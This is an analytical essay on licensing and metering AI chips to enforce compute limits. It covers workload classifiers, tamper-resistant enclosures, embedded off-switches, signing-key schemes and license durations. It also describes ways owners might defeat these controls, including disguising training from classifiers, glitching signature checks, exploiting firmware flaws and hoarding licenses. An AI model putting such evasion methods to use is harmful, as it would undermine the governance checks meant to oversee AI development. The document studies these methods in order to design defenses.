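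Even a perfect log for each model would miss much of the work behind it. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that it could omit operations whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts to generate training examples. The omission could be much larger in research. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments, and a researcher reads the results and types the best setting into the next training run. The new model's log would not include the operations from those experiments, but the chips' meters would have counted them all. A government trying to slow research would therefore learn more from the total operations counted on a laboratory's chips than from a detailed history of each model.

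### Was it training, inference or research?

A count of operations doesn't distinguish between training, inference and research any better than a count of ticks does. A regulator who wanted to restrict training but not inference would need other evidence. One option is a workload classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples to recognize training from measurements such as power and memory use.

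Classifiers identify AI training well when nobody tries to fool them. Ansari reports 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, in cloud data centers whose users had no reason to disguise their work. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate disguise, but three studies have since done so.

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second on nine models of chip. Over five rounds, they devised ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognize them. The classifier was 98.2 percent accurate overall. It averaged 95.2 percent on types of disguise it had not been trained on, but only 43 to 87 percent when the disguise exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. Once trained on a disguise,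 it caught that disguise every time. The results are encouraging, but the same two researchers designed both the disguises and the defense, and a government's engineers might find better disguises. The results also depend on the chip's readings being true.

False alarms are another difficulty. In the pooled test, the classifier wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the 30-second periods in which no training took place. At that rate, a regulator checking every 30 seconds would get more than 80 false alarms a day from a chip that did no training. The regulator could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but would then miss more hidden training. Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the usage logs and examining them again with later classifiers, which might deter an owner who can hide training from today's classifiers.

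Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a close relative of the H100, rather than use the chip's own readings. The sensor took ten million readings a second. From five seconds of current, their classifier could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy, even for AI models that were not in its training data. It detected training at least 99 percent of the time under three of the four ways they tried to disguise it. Under the fourth, it detected training 48 to 88 percent of the time, which rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule for spotting when training updates the weights.

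The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent. On a chip with a cycle allowance, the same training would use 1.4 to 3.3 times as many cycles, so the meter discourages disguise unless the owner can use the cover work. But the sensor needs physical access to the chip and probably a permanent presence at the site, which offline licensing otherwise avoids.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also measured the current of an H200, but trained the detector only on activity the owner had declared, which was either idling or running inference. The detector flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is tolerable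 for one chip, but at that rate 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. If the owner trains a model while the inspector is recording, the detector may later miss hidden training without raising any false alarms. Kimpson tested only one chip and one small model, and didn't test an owner who adjusts the disguise to defeat the detector.

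None of the three studies tries to separate research from other uses. An AI agent doing research is running a trained model, so its work would fit a declaration of inference. A small experimental training run can also resemble a customer's routine adjustment of a model. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a language model could look for disguised work by examining the chip's code and usage records on site, without revealing them to the regulator. Nobody has shown that a language model could judge what the work is for in this way.

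## How hard would the limit be to remove?

So far we have assumed that the license check and the meter work as the manufacturer intended. But an owner may keep a chip in a private building for years, and may have engineers, tools and a strong reason to tamper with it. Designers have proposed three ways to make tampering difficult, which differ mainly in where the limit is enforced.

The quickest version of the limit relies on what the chip already has: a firmware check like the one Petrie proposed in 2024, and the counters Nvidia built for its engineers. Secure boot protects this version against altered software, but much less well against an owner who physically attacks the chip in a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne describe a common class of attack called glitching, which disturbs the chip's power supply so that the signature check passes when it should fail. Repeating the check and comparing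 the results makes glitching harder. However, Ansari cites RAND's finding that the H100's security features are designed to separate cloud customers from one another and don't protect the chip's own operation against physical attack.

FlexHEG moves the enforcement to a guarantee processor and seals that processor in a protective enclosure with the AI chip. Petrie's 2025 design, embedded off-switches, builds thousands of small locks into the AI chip's own circuits and needs no enclosure. Each lock needs its own license.

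Both designs require new hardware. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank IFP, explains why that might be worthwhile. Software alone could in theory prove what a chip has done, but such proofs still require far too much computation to be practical for AI. Without protected hardware, an owner has many easy ways to undermine monitoring.

### A second processor in a sealed box

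Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be much simpler than the AI chip, so that its designers can publish every detail without revealing Nvidia's trade secrets. Governments that don't trust one another could then study the design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. A device could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority when they disagree.

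In the more secure version, the guarantee processor controls the interlock on the chip's data path, so it can observe the work, or cut it off, without relying on the AI chip's own reports. Petrie and Aarne had already roughly estimated how much computing the encryption would take when Ansari wrote in 2026 that published work had not yet addressed the design's effect on performance. On an H100, encrypting all PCIe traffic would take computing equal to about 0.5 percent of the chip's capacity, NVLink traffic about 3 percent, and memory traffic about 11 percent. Petrie and Aarne didn't estimate the delays, which could matter more when thousands of chips wait for one another's results.

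The easiest place for an outside company to put an interlock is the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the data center. Data center owners can replace these cards, and Amazon already fits its own in Nvidia's 72-chip racks. But the chips in such a rack exchange data over NVLink, which bypasses the card, so an experiment that fits in one rack would send little through the interlock. This gap would matter most to a government worried about many modest experiments. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the card could also read the chips' memory, but warn that a sophisticated owner might falsify those readings.

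The enclosure has to detect attempts to break in. Its walls contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if somebody cuts or drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and temperature changes, and a battery keeps them working when the chip has no power. *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early description of the idea, also proposes protecting a clock this way so that licenses could expire on a fixed date.

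When the sensors detect tampering, the device wipes its secret keys, so it can no longer sign statements that an inspector would believe. It can also destroy the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes keeping this response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, a foreign buyer would have to worry that another government could destroy the chips in its data center.

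A sealed box makes cooling and repairs harder. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through walls meant to keep intruders out. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have an interruption about every 26 days. Meta traced 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions to hardware. Technicians could fix some interruptions without opening the rack, but every opening gives the owner a chance to tamper. A smaller enclosure around each chip would need opening less often, but it would have to fit that model of chip much more closely.

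### Ten thousand small locks

Each lock in Petrie's 2025 design, which he calls a security block, controls a small piece of circuitry that the chip needs to work properly. That circuitry could be a switch at a fork in the chip's internal data routes, which sends a packet left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. A random number generator, a circuit that checks signatures, and a counter that holds the block's allowance sit beside the switch.

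When the power comes on, the allowance is zero and the switch doesn't work. The block sends out a fresh random number and checks the issuer's signed reply against a public key built permanently into the silicon. If the reply is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. Each use of the switch lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the switch stops working until the block receives another license.

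The circuit that checks signatures makes up nearly all of the block. It needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, while the random number generator can need as few as 70 transistors. Petrie estimates that the whole block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. An H100 has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would use about half a percent of the chip's transistors.

Every block needs its own license, so renewal is a much larger job than in the firmware design. A data center with 10,000 chips and 10,000 blocks per chip would send out 100 million random numbers for each renewal, and the issuer would have to produce 100 million signatures instead of 10,000. At 64 bytes per signature, a common size, the replies would total 6.4 gigabytes, which somebody could still carry on a memory stick.

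The blocks would probably be better at disabling a chip than at measuring its total computation. Each block counts only how often its own circuit operates, and a data switch might operate very often in one job and rarely in another that involves the same amount of arithmetic. A regulator enforcing a cap on total operations would probably want a separate operations meter as well.

### Why the number of locks matters

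If a chip has thousands of separate locks, an attacker has to bypass all of them, rather than find a single weakness as in most attacks. Suppose an attacker can bypass a lock without damaging the circuitry beside it 999 times out of 1,000. For a chip with 10,000 locks, the chance of bypassing them all without damage is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. The attacker would ruin about 22,000 chips, on average, for each one unlocked.

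The attacker may not need to bypass every block, however. Petrie writes in one place that an attacker would have to defeat them all, and in another that defeating most of them would be enough. If the attacker had to bypass only 5,000 blocks, the chance of success would rise to about 1 in 150. How many blocks an attacker could leave in place depends on whether the chip can still produce correct results with some of its circuitry disabled. Petrie proposes that auditors check the layout to make sure that several blocks guard each route through the chip.

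The calculation also assumes that bypassing one block makes the next no easier to bypass. This is plausible for attacks that alter one circuit at a time, but not for attacks that exploit a design mistake. If every block accepts a certain kind of forged license, an attacker who discovers this can unlock the whole chip at once, along with every other chip of that model. Petrie would therefore combine several kinds of block in one chip. Some would use different signature methods, some would use fuse counters instead of random numbers, and some would use a long list of secret bits shared with the issuer instead of cryptography. This would help only if each kind guarded enough of the chip to spoil the chip's results when the other kinds failed.

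Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors are enough for each block, because designers of smartcards and payment terminals have had to add a lot of circuitry to prevent leaks through power use or timing. That circuitry mainly protects secrets, though, and Petrie's main block stores none. The blocks would still need some protection against glitching. But even if each one took five times as many transistors, 10,000 of them would use only 2.5 percent of an H100's transistors, and a designer could use fewer blocks.

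### How far will the owner go?

How strong the protection must be depends on who owns the chips. O'Gara and colleagues use the CNAS report's scale, which distinguishes owners by how much they would spend on an attack and how much they fear being discovered.

The mildest threat is an owner who will not risk detection, such as a company under domestic regulation. Petrie and Aarne expect that such a company could let only a few employees know it was removing the limit, because any of them might report it. They note that dozens of people at Volkswagen worked on the changes that let its cars pass emissions tests. A company would probably prefer to use a firmware flaw that it could later call an accident, or to tamper with a few chips that it could report as lost. Signed firmware, visible seals and occasional inspections should stop most of this.

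A state that secretly breaks an agreement it signed can do much more. It might assign hundreds of specialists to removing the limit, and if it helped design the enclosure, it could have left a subtle weakness there. But it still wants to hide the tampering, so tamper-evident seals can work against it too. Suppose the state has 100,000 sealed chips and tampers with 1,000 of them. Inspectors who examine 300 chips at random have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one broken seal. If the seals reveal only half of the tampering, the chance is still about 78 percent. Inspectors would probably miss tampering with only ten chips, but ten chips add very little computing power.

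These odds depend on inspectors being able to choose any chip. If the state can declare altered chips lost or under repair, it can keep them out of the sample. An agreement would need to limit how many chips an owner may report as unavailable.

Tamper evidence doesn't stop an owner who cheats openly. A state that withdraws from the agreement and expels the inspectors can break the seals and keep using the chips. The chip therefore has to become useless before anyone can remove the limit. Wiping its keys may not be enough, because the chip might run without them. Petrie and Aarne consider locking the chip's firmware with a key that depends on the intact enclosure, but an attacker who obtained a single unlocked copy could use it on every chip. They conclude that tampering should permanently disable the chip. For example, the enclosure could send a surge of voltage through the chip or trigger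 thousands of one-time fuses in its circuits. Designers could add the surge mechanism to existing chips, but the fuses would require a new chip design.

A self-destructing chip also has to avoid destroying itself by mistake. If each enclosure gave a false alarm only once in 1,000 years, a company with 100,000 of them would still lose about 100 chips a year. A designer can make the sensors less sensitive, but that also makes it easier for an attacker to tamper with the chip undetected.

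The flexHEG designers have become more cautious about how well an enclosure would hold. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) aimed for an enclosure that would resist tampering even by states. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought that a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, which protect small cryptographic processors, though they couldn't estimate the cost per device. Only four devices on the market had the top rating under the US government's standard for such equipment. Nobody had publicly broken those four, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also warns that existing protections may not be good enough for high-stakes agreements between states, and suggests that the parties design new ones together.

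Embedded off-switches are promising against an openly hostile owner because they don't have to detect an attack. The chip won't work unless the attacker gets past enough blocks. Petrie mainly considers an attacker running a secret project with a billion dollars, and he aims to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips. That budget allows $100,000 per chip, so any attack that costs more than this would be too expensive. He treats defending against a state that attacks openly as a more ambitious goal. Nobody has measured what either attacker would have to spend.

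Even a successful attack could be useful only briefly. O'Gara and colleagues assume that AI chips stay in service for around three years and that manufacturers fix known weaknesses in each new generation. An attacker who needs two years to find a method would get about one year of use without the limit, then have to start again on the next model. However, this protection works only while the attacker needs new chips from a participating manufacturer.

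### One flaw for every chip

Responding to the RAND and CNAS proposals, security practitioner Rohlf (2024) compared them to the copy protection on films and games. He argued that a licensing mechanism would have to be nearly perfect to have lasting value. Above all, it would have to make an attacker repeat the work of breaking it for every chip. If the firmware contains a flaw that lets an owner run any code, an attacker who finds it can use it on every chip with almost no extra effort.

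By this standard, the classes of attack that Petrie lists differ greatly in how much damage one success can do:

| Class of attack | Main defenses | Does one success open other chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the firmware or license logic | Small programs that designers can prove correct; updates | Yes, every chip with the same flaw |
| Work that avoids the guarded circuits | Audits of the chip's layout | Yes, every chip with the same layout |
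| Glitching | Detectors; random timing; many separate blocks | Only the method carries over |
| Physical changes to the circuits | Features too small for common tools; locks placed right beside the circuitry they control | Only the method carries over |
| Extraction of secret keys | No stored secrets, or different ones in each block | Not if every chip has its own keys |
| Hidden weakness added in design or manufacture | Audits; scans of randomly chosen chips | Yes, possibly a whole production run |
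| Weakness in the cryptography | Several different methods in one chip | Yes, every chip that relies on that method |

The CNAS report cited the iPhone's security processor, which has resisted attacks well in recent years. Rohlf replied that a government trying to escape export controls would spend far more than anybody spends on unlocking phones. He added that updates would be hard to deliver because the opponent would have the chips.

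The designers don't appear to have answered Rohlf directly, but their later work addresses several of his points. Thousands of embedded blocks force a physical attacker to repeat the work on each chip. To address software flaws, Dalrymple, one of the concept's developers, pointed in his talk *flexHEG* (2025) to HACMS, a program run by the US military research agency DARPA. He said it had shown that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs by proving mathematically that the code meets its specification. This seems feasible for a small guarantee processor, but much less so for all the firmware on an AI chip. A proof also can't rule out a mistake in the specification or a glitch in the hardware that runs the code.

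To make owners install updates, Petrie and Aarne propose that each license state the oldest firmware version it works with. An owner who refused an update could then not use the chip after the current license ran out. With three-month licenses, the owner could still exploit a known flaw for up to three months. And if the flaw lets the owner skip the license check, refusing to renew the license has no effect. Rohlf's criticism therefore still applies to the firmware design, the only one of the three that could be added to existing chips quickly.

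Rohlf also argued that the scheme offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful chip has the mechanism, because an opponent will use whichever chips are easiest to get. This is overstated for export enforcement, because a smuggler who has to find older chips gets fewer of them and pays more. The objection is much stronger against a cap on total operations, since work done on chips without meters would not be counted.

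### How long would it take?

Ansari places flexHEG, on-chip metering and off-switches at the third of four levels on a scale from deployable now to speculative. All three still need research, but Ansari considers data center inspections deployable today.

There has been little public testing. Petrie and Aarne mention one flexHEG prototype, which measures a chip's power use in fine detail from the outside. This is a start on monitoring, but it doesn't show whether an enclosure could keep an attacker out. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, enclosures and attempts to break them. Petrie and Aarne envision $10 million to $100 million for flexHEG alone.

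The engineering looks manageable. Petrie and Aarne divide it into four projects, and their estimates add up to roughly 40 to 90 person-years of work, not counting the final integration. Most of the wait comes from the chip industry. Petrie and Aarne guess that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that a generation of chips then takes another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. Together, these steps would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, so if manufacturers started in October 2026, the change would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034. CNAS reached a similar total by adding its estimate for development to the four years it allowed for the chips to spread widely enough.

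Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, before companies finished the data centers they were then planning. Replacing network cards or other parts in existing servers would be faster, taking perhaps two to four years if the parts fit in easily. But an enclosure added later is easier to separate from the chip, so the faster approach would be somewhat less secure.

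### Chips without meters

Epoch AI's estimate is of when older chips stop being competitive, not when they stop working. Epoch AI also reports that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips has been multiplying by about 2.3 each year. If every new chip had a meter from a certain date and that growth continued, chips without meters would provide 43 percent of the total after one year, 19 percent after two and 8 percent after three. But as long as the unmetered chips kept running, they could still do as much work as all the world's Nvidia chips together on the day metering began.

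Delay makes this problem much bigger. At the same rate of growth, the number of unmetered chips would multiply by 2.3 if the new designs took one year and by 28 if they took four. Petrie and Aarne doubt that this growth can continue past 2030, because the chips would start to need a significant share of the world's electricity.

A cap that covered only metered chips would therefore miss a great deal at first. An agreement could require owners to register older chips, open their data centers to inspectors, and retire the chips over time. It could also require monitoring from outside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes tapping the cables of a computing cluster so that a separate facility can check its work. Neither side would have to trust a processor made by the other. The hardware would split the light in optical fibers and block hidden messages, so the owner couldn't secretly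 send out the results of undeclared work.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar system that operators could in principle build from ordinary parts. It relies on guards, access controls and site inspections instead of secure chips. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post about the same system, describes it as an early design that no one has yet tried to break in a laboratory.

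These systems could show that older chips were doing forbidden work, but they wouldn't stop them. Someone on site would have to turn the chips off, and a government that had openly broken the agreement could refuse. The monitors would also have to know where the chips were. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also lists secret factories, which could make new chips without the mechanism, as one way around an agreement.

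## Who would issue licenses, and how often?

Even a tamper-proof chip runs for as long as someone keeps signing its licenses, so a smuggler who deceives the issuer through a front company doesn't need to break the hardware. An honest owner could lose the use of a data center if the issuer's servers fail or a foreign government stops signing.

### One renewal from start to finish

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips in a data center with no internet connection, and each license lasts a week. A few days before the licenses run out, the company's software lists the chips' device IDs. In Petrie's firmware design, the company sends this list directly to the regulator, for example through a web portal. The regulator can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.

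The regulator then decides whether this owner may use these chips. It might compare the IDs with sales records and a list of stolen chips. If an inspector has found 200 chips missing, the regulator can refuse those 200 and approve the rest. It then writes and signs a new license for each approved chip.

Petrie suggests that the regulator pass the signed files to the chip maker, which could distribute them from its existing servers. The regulator wouldn't have to run a large download service, and the chip maker couldn't approve a chip by accident because it wouldn't have the signing key. At 200 bytes per license, the whole batch would take two megabytes. An employee would copy it onto a drive and carry it into the data center, where software would load each file into the matching chip.

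The issuer can attach conditions to a renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that owners might first have to report their chips' activity or location, or show that the chips are operating within other built-in limits. Petrie and Aarne would allow renewal only after auditors had received evidence that the owner followed the agreed rules. Such conditions make licensing much more powerful, because the issuer can enforce rules that no chip could check by itself by refusing to renew the license.

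The license terms affect how much the issuer learns. At a minimum, it learns how many chips each owner has and roughly how busy those chips are, since an owner who asks for twice as many licenses is probably doing more work. It doesn't need the owner's code, training data, model weights or customer list. Petrie thinks most owners would prefer occasional paperwork to a regulator with remote access to their machines.

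If a license has conditions, the chip's owner may have to reveal much more. A flexHEG device could limit this by sending the issuer narrow statements. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example "this device is in an allowable area." The issuer would learn that the chip was in a permitted region, but not where. A chip with only the firmware version couldn't provide most of these statements, so the owner would have to hand over records or admit auditors. Even the minimum could be too much for a military laboratory, because a list of device IDs reveals how much computing power the laboratory has.

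### Who should hold the signing key?

The chip maker would be the most convenient issuer, since it knows every device it has made and already sends its customers software. But Petrie argues that it probably shouldn't decide whether to grant licenses, because it has a conflict of interest. For example, refusing a license brings bad publicity, and the chip maker may lose a customer.

Even if a regulator decides who gets licenses, the chip maker still signs the firmware, so it could approve a version that replaces the regulator's public key or has no license check. Petrie warns that an attacker might steal the firmware key, which the regulator doesn't control, or persuade an employee to add a backdoor.

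A national regulator could issue the licenses instead, but the proposals differ on which nation's. For export enforcement, the exporting country would be the natural signer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement among the states where companies produce the latest AI chips. These states could require each chip to have a co-processor that needs a continuing supply of signed certificates from another party. If somebody diverted a batch of chips, that party would stop providing the certificates.

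Alternatively, the government of the country where the chip is used could sign the licenses, an option that appears in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. That government has legal authority over the owner and can send inspectors without anyone else's permission. This arrangement works well against thieves and lawbreaking companies, but not if the government itself wants to break an international agreement, since it would keep renewing its own licenses.

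*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would allow either a national regulator or a treaty body to set quotas and issue licenses, taking into account current risks and whether the owner has followed safety rules. A treaty body would be less likely to favor one country. But if it alone signed the licenses, anyone who stole its signing key could issue valid licenses for every chip in the scheme.

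A stolen signing key is hard to replace. The regulator would create a new pair of keys, and the chip maker would send out firmware containing the new public key. Honest owners would install it, but an owner with forged licenses could keep the old firmware, which would accept forgeries indefinitely. The problem is worse for the embedded off-switches that Petrie later proposed. Their public key is built permanently into the silicon, so the issuer could stop a stolen key from being used only by retiring the chips that rely on it.

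### Two signatures out of three

To reduce this risk, Petrie suggests that several regulators sign each license, or that the chip accept a license signed by some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. With three regulators, the chip would store three public keys and require signatures matching at least two of them. A thief with one regulator's key could not forge a license, and no regulator acting alone could help a favored company or punish a disfavored one.

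The required number of signatures also determines how easily the issuers can stop a chip. If *k* of *n* issuers must sign, a thief needs *k* keys to forge a license, and *n* − *k* + 1 issuers must refuse to sign to block one. For a given *n*, raising *k* therefore makes forgery harder and blocking easier. The last column of this table assumes that each issuer is out of service 1 percent of the time, independently of the others.

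| Rule | Keys needed to forge a license | Refusals needed to stop a chip | Time when nobody can get a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 | 3 | 0.0001 percent |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.03 percent |
| All three | 3 | 1 | 3 percent |

The flexHEG reports discuss the options at both ends of this table. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a signature from any one of several major states could be enough to renew a license, so nobody's chips would stop unless all those states agreed to withhold their signatures. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also mentions requiring signatures from all or a majority of a group of governments, so that they can hold one another to account.

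The choice depends on what the licenses are for. If the aim is to disable chips held by criminals, the states will usually agree, and letting any one state issue a license protects everyone else from a hostile issuer. But that rule cannot hold the states themselves to a total cap, because each could license its own chips without limit. To enforce a cap between rivals, at least one rival of the state that holds the chips must sign each license.

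Such a rule gives rivals power over each other's computing, which *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats as a possible advantage. Each bloc of states could disable much of the others' AI computing, but would not be expected to do so regularly. A state that was falling behind could use the threat to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology.

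The same power can lead to deadlock. The report examines this for updates to the rules on flexHEG chips, but licenses have the same problem. In its basic scheme, each update lasts for a fixed time, such as three months, and every approving state must sign the next one. If they can't agree in time, all the chips lock down. One state could demand large concessions in return for its signature. A state that had secretly found a way around the locks would be especially dangerous, because it could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign and keep using its own.

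One remedy is to let a smaller number of states extend the old rules while the dispute continues. If a single state can do this, it might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centers. If two of three states must agree, they can join forces against the third. The report suggests exposing secret extensions by keeping each state's private key inside a flexHEG processor that numbers everything it signs. An agreement on licenses could similarly let two of three issuers grant one-week licenses at the last agreed level during a dispute.

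States could also have different numbers of votes. If *k* of *n* votes are needed, a state with *n* − *k* + 1 votes can block a decision by itself. (The report gives *n* − *k*, which is one too few.) According to the report, major states would probably insist on having enough votes to block decisions, which would bring back the veto and the deadlock.

The report uses a simple model with two blocs to examine whether rival states would stay in such an agreement. Each bloc values the agreement at 1, winning an AI race at *U*, and either losing the race or a catastrophe at 0. In the model, an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, and otherwise the bloc that broke the agreement wins with probability *p*. Breaking the agreement is then worth *U* × (1 − *d*) × *p*, and a bloc gains nothing by doing so if this is less than 1.

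With *U* at 1.5 and *d* at 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as *p* is below 74 percent. If *U* is 2, the limit falls to 56 percent, and even a small head start would make cheating attractive. These inputs are illustrative assumptions, so the model can't predict what a government would do, but it shows the danger of a veto over licenses. If the other bloc can respond immediately, *p* should be close to 50 percent, but a bloc that had escaped the locks and could refuse its rival's renewals might raise *p* far above that.

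Nobody has built a joint system of this kind. Ansari places a related idea, in which several parties must sign before a large training run can start, at the lowest of four levels of readiness. Open questions include who would look after the keys and what should happen when one party doesn't answer. The second question is difficult for licensing because a chip can detect that a signature is missing but can't determine whether the cause is a deliberate refusal, a broken server or a slow office.

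### How long should a license last?

After the issuer refuses to renew, a chip can use up what it already has:

**Longest running time after refusal = (allowance left + stored licenses) ÷ rate of use**

Suppose a license covers a week of continuous work and the owner may keep two more in reserve. If the issuer refuses further licenses just after the chip has started a new one, the chip can run continuously for another 21 days, 7 on the current license and 14 on the two in reserve.

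Without a reserve, chips can run for at most 7 days after renewal is refused. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the week, about a seventh of a large fleet will stop each day. The average chip has half a license left when renewal is refused, so the fleet does the equivalent of 3.5 days of full work before the last chip stops.

The next table compares different license lengths for chips that run continuously.

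| License length | Longest running time, no reserve | Longest running time, two in reserve | Full-fleet work left, no reserve | Signatures per second for a million chips | Licenses per chip in five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 3 days | Half a day | 11.6 | 1,826 |
| 7 days | 7 days | 21 days | 3.5 days | 1.7 | 261 |
| 30 days | 30 days | 90 days | 15 days | 0.4 | 61 |
| 90 days | 90 days | 270 days | 45 days | 0.1 | 21 |

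Signing the licenses would take little computing power. Renewing a million chips every week requires about 1.7 signatures a second, and an ordinary server can produce thousands a second. Even if each chip had 10,000 embedded locks, each needing its own license, the issuer would need about 16,500 signatures a second, which a small group of servers could handle. Deciding whether to grant licenses would take longer, but the regulator would mostly be judging owners rather than individual chips.

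The right-hand column matters more for existing hardware, because a chip that records each license by burning a fuse may not have 261 fuses to spare, let alone 1,826. O'Gara and colleagues do not specify how much work a license should allow, and note that more frequent renewals have both advantages and drawbacks. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the rules on flexHEG chips should at first expire after about a month, so that owners install repairs quickly, and should last longer once the firmware is stable. Their lifetimes might have to become shorter again if AI began to develop very fast.

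Whether a delay is acceptable depends on how much computing an owner can do during it. A fleet of 100,000 H100s running at its peak 16-bit rate could do about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 3.5 days, the average time left on a weekly license. If every chip also had two weekly licenses in reserve, the average would rise to 17.5 days, enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. This is more than the reporting threshold in the revoked executive order, although a real training run would achieve well under the peak rate. A regulator worried about one last training run should therefore care more about the reserve than about the length of each license.

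An owner could also spread the remaining work over a longer time. With three weekly licenses per chip, the owner could run a third of the chips at a time and keep some of them running for 63 days instead of 21, though the total work would be the same. A regulator can therefore predict the most work the fleet will do after a refusal, but not when that work will end.

If renewal dates are spread out, a refusal to renew licenses would interrupt a giant training run well before it stopped automated research. In a cluster of 10,000 chips with weekly licenses and no reserve, one chip would stop about every minute. A training run that needed all 10,000 would fail almost immediately, and the owner would have to restart it on fewer chips. Small experiments could continue on whichever chips still had an allowance, in some cases for nearly the whole week.

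The main drawback of short licenses for honest owners is the risk of an outage. If a cyberattack shuts down the issuer for ten days, all chips on weekly licenses will stop before it ends unless their owners have licenses in reserve. Two reserve licenses would keep them all running. But a reserve that carries honest owners through a two-week outage also gives defiant owners two more weeks of computing. The issuer can lessen this conflict by making outages rarer, for example with backup servers in several places, but can't remove it, because a chip can't detect why its next license hasn't arrived.

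### Saving licenses for later

An owner who expects to be refused a license may try to build up a larger reserve of unused licenses than the issuer intended. Suppose a company with 10,000 chips collects a license for every chip every week but runs only half the chips. After ten weeks, each idle chip has ten unused licenses, enough for 70 days. If the issuer then stops renewing, those 5,000 chips can do as much work as the whole fleet would in 35 days, whereas the issuer had expected 3.5 days' worth from a fleet with no reserve.

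Petrie proposes that the regulator ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before issuing more. The chip would sign a statement giving the number of the last license it had used. If the rules allowed two licenses in reserve, the regulator would send number 11 only after the chip had started number 9. An idle chip would receive no more licenses, and its owner could apply again when the chip was needed.

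This remedy requires a chip that can report its license use in a way the owner can't fake. Each renewal also becomes a two-way exchange, because somebody has to carry those reports out of an isolated data center before bringing new licenses in. This adds little effort if the same person makes both trips. A chip avoids the problem if it sends a fresh random number with each license request or has a protected clock that can enforce an expiry date.

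Sometimes one state will want proof that another has not issued a license. A government might claim that 5,000 chips were lost at sea when it had moved them to a secret data center. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls this the "missing chips problem" and suggests that the government could restore trust by proving that nobody had licensed those chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that this is harder than proving that a license was issued, which can be done by showing the license.

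If a protected device numbered every signature, inspectors could ask for the complete series and check it for gaps. Joint signing is simpler, because a rival whose signature is required can refuse to sign for the missing chips without relying on anyone else's records.

### An off-switch in foreign hands

The strongest resistance to licensing is likely to come from governments and companies that don't want a foreign power to be able to stop their machines. In the summer of 2025, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its AI chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). That August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in the company's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them.

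Reber pointed out that CT and MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems all use Nvidia's chips. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs* (2025) quotes his warning that such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since it wants to sell chips to customers who fear American control, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

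The dispute continued when Nvidia developed software to estimate where its chips are. According to TRT World, installation would be optional, and the software would measure communication delays between the chips and Nvidia's servers. China's cybersecurity regulator nevertheless asked whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems, which Nvidia denied. A compulsory license is much more intrusive than an optional tool that only reports a location, so a licensed chip would probably meet far more suspicion.

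Supporters of licensing have a good answer to part of Reber's warning. A license contains a few numbers and a signature, and it doesn't give the issuer access to the owner's computers. A hacker who stole the signing key could use it to create licenses that keep chips running, but not to shut chips down. To do that, an attacker would have to keep the issuer from signing licenses until the owners' reserves ran out.

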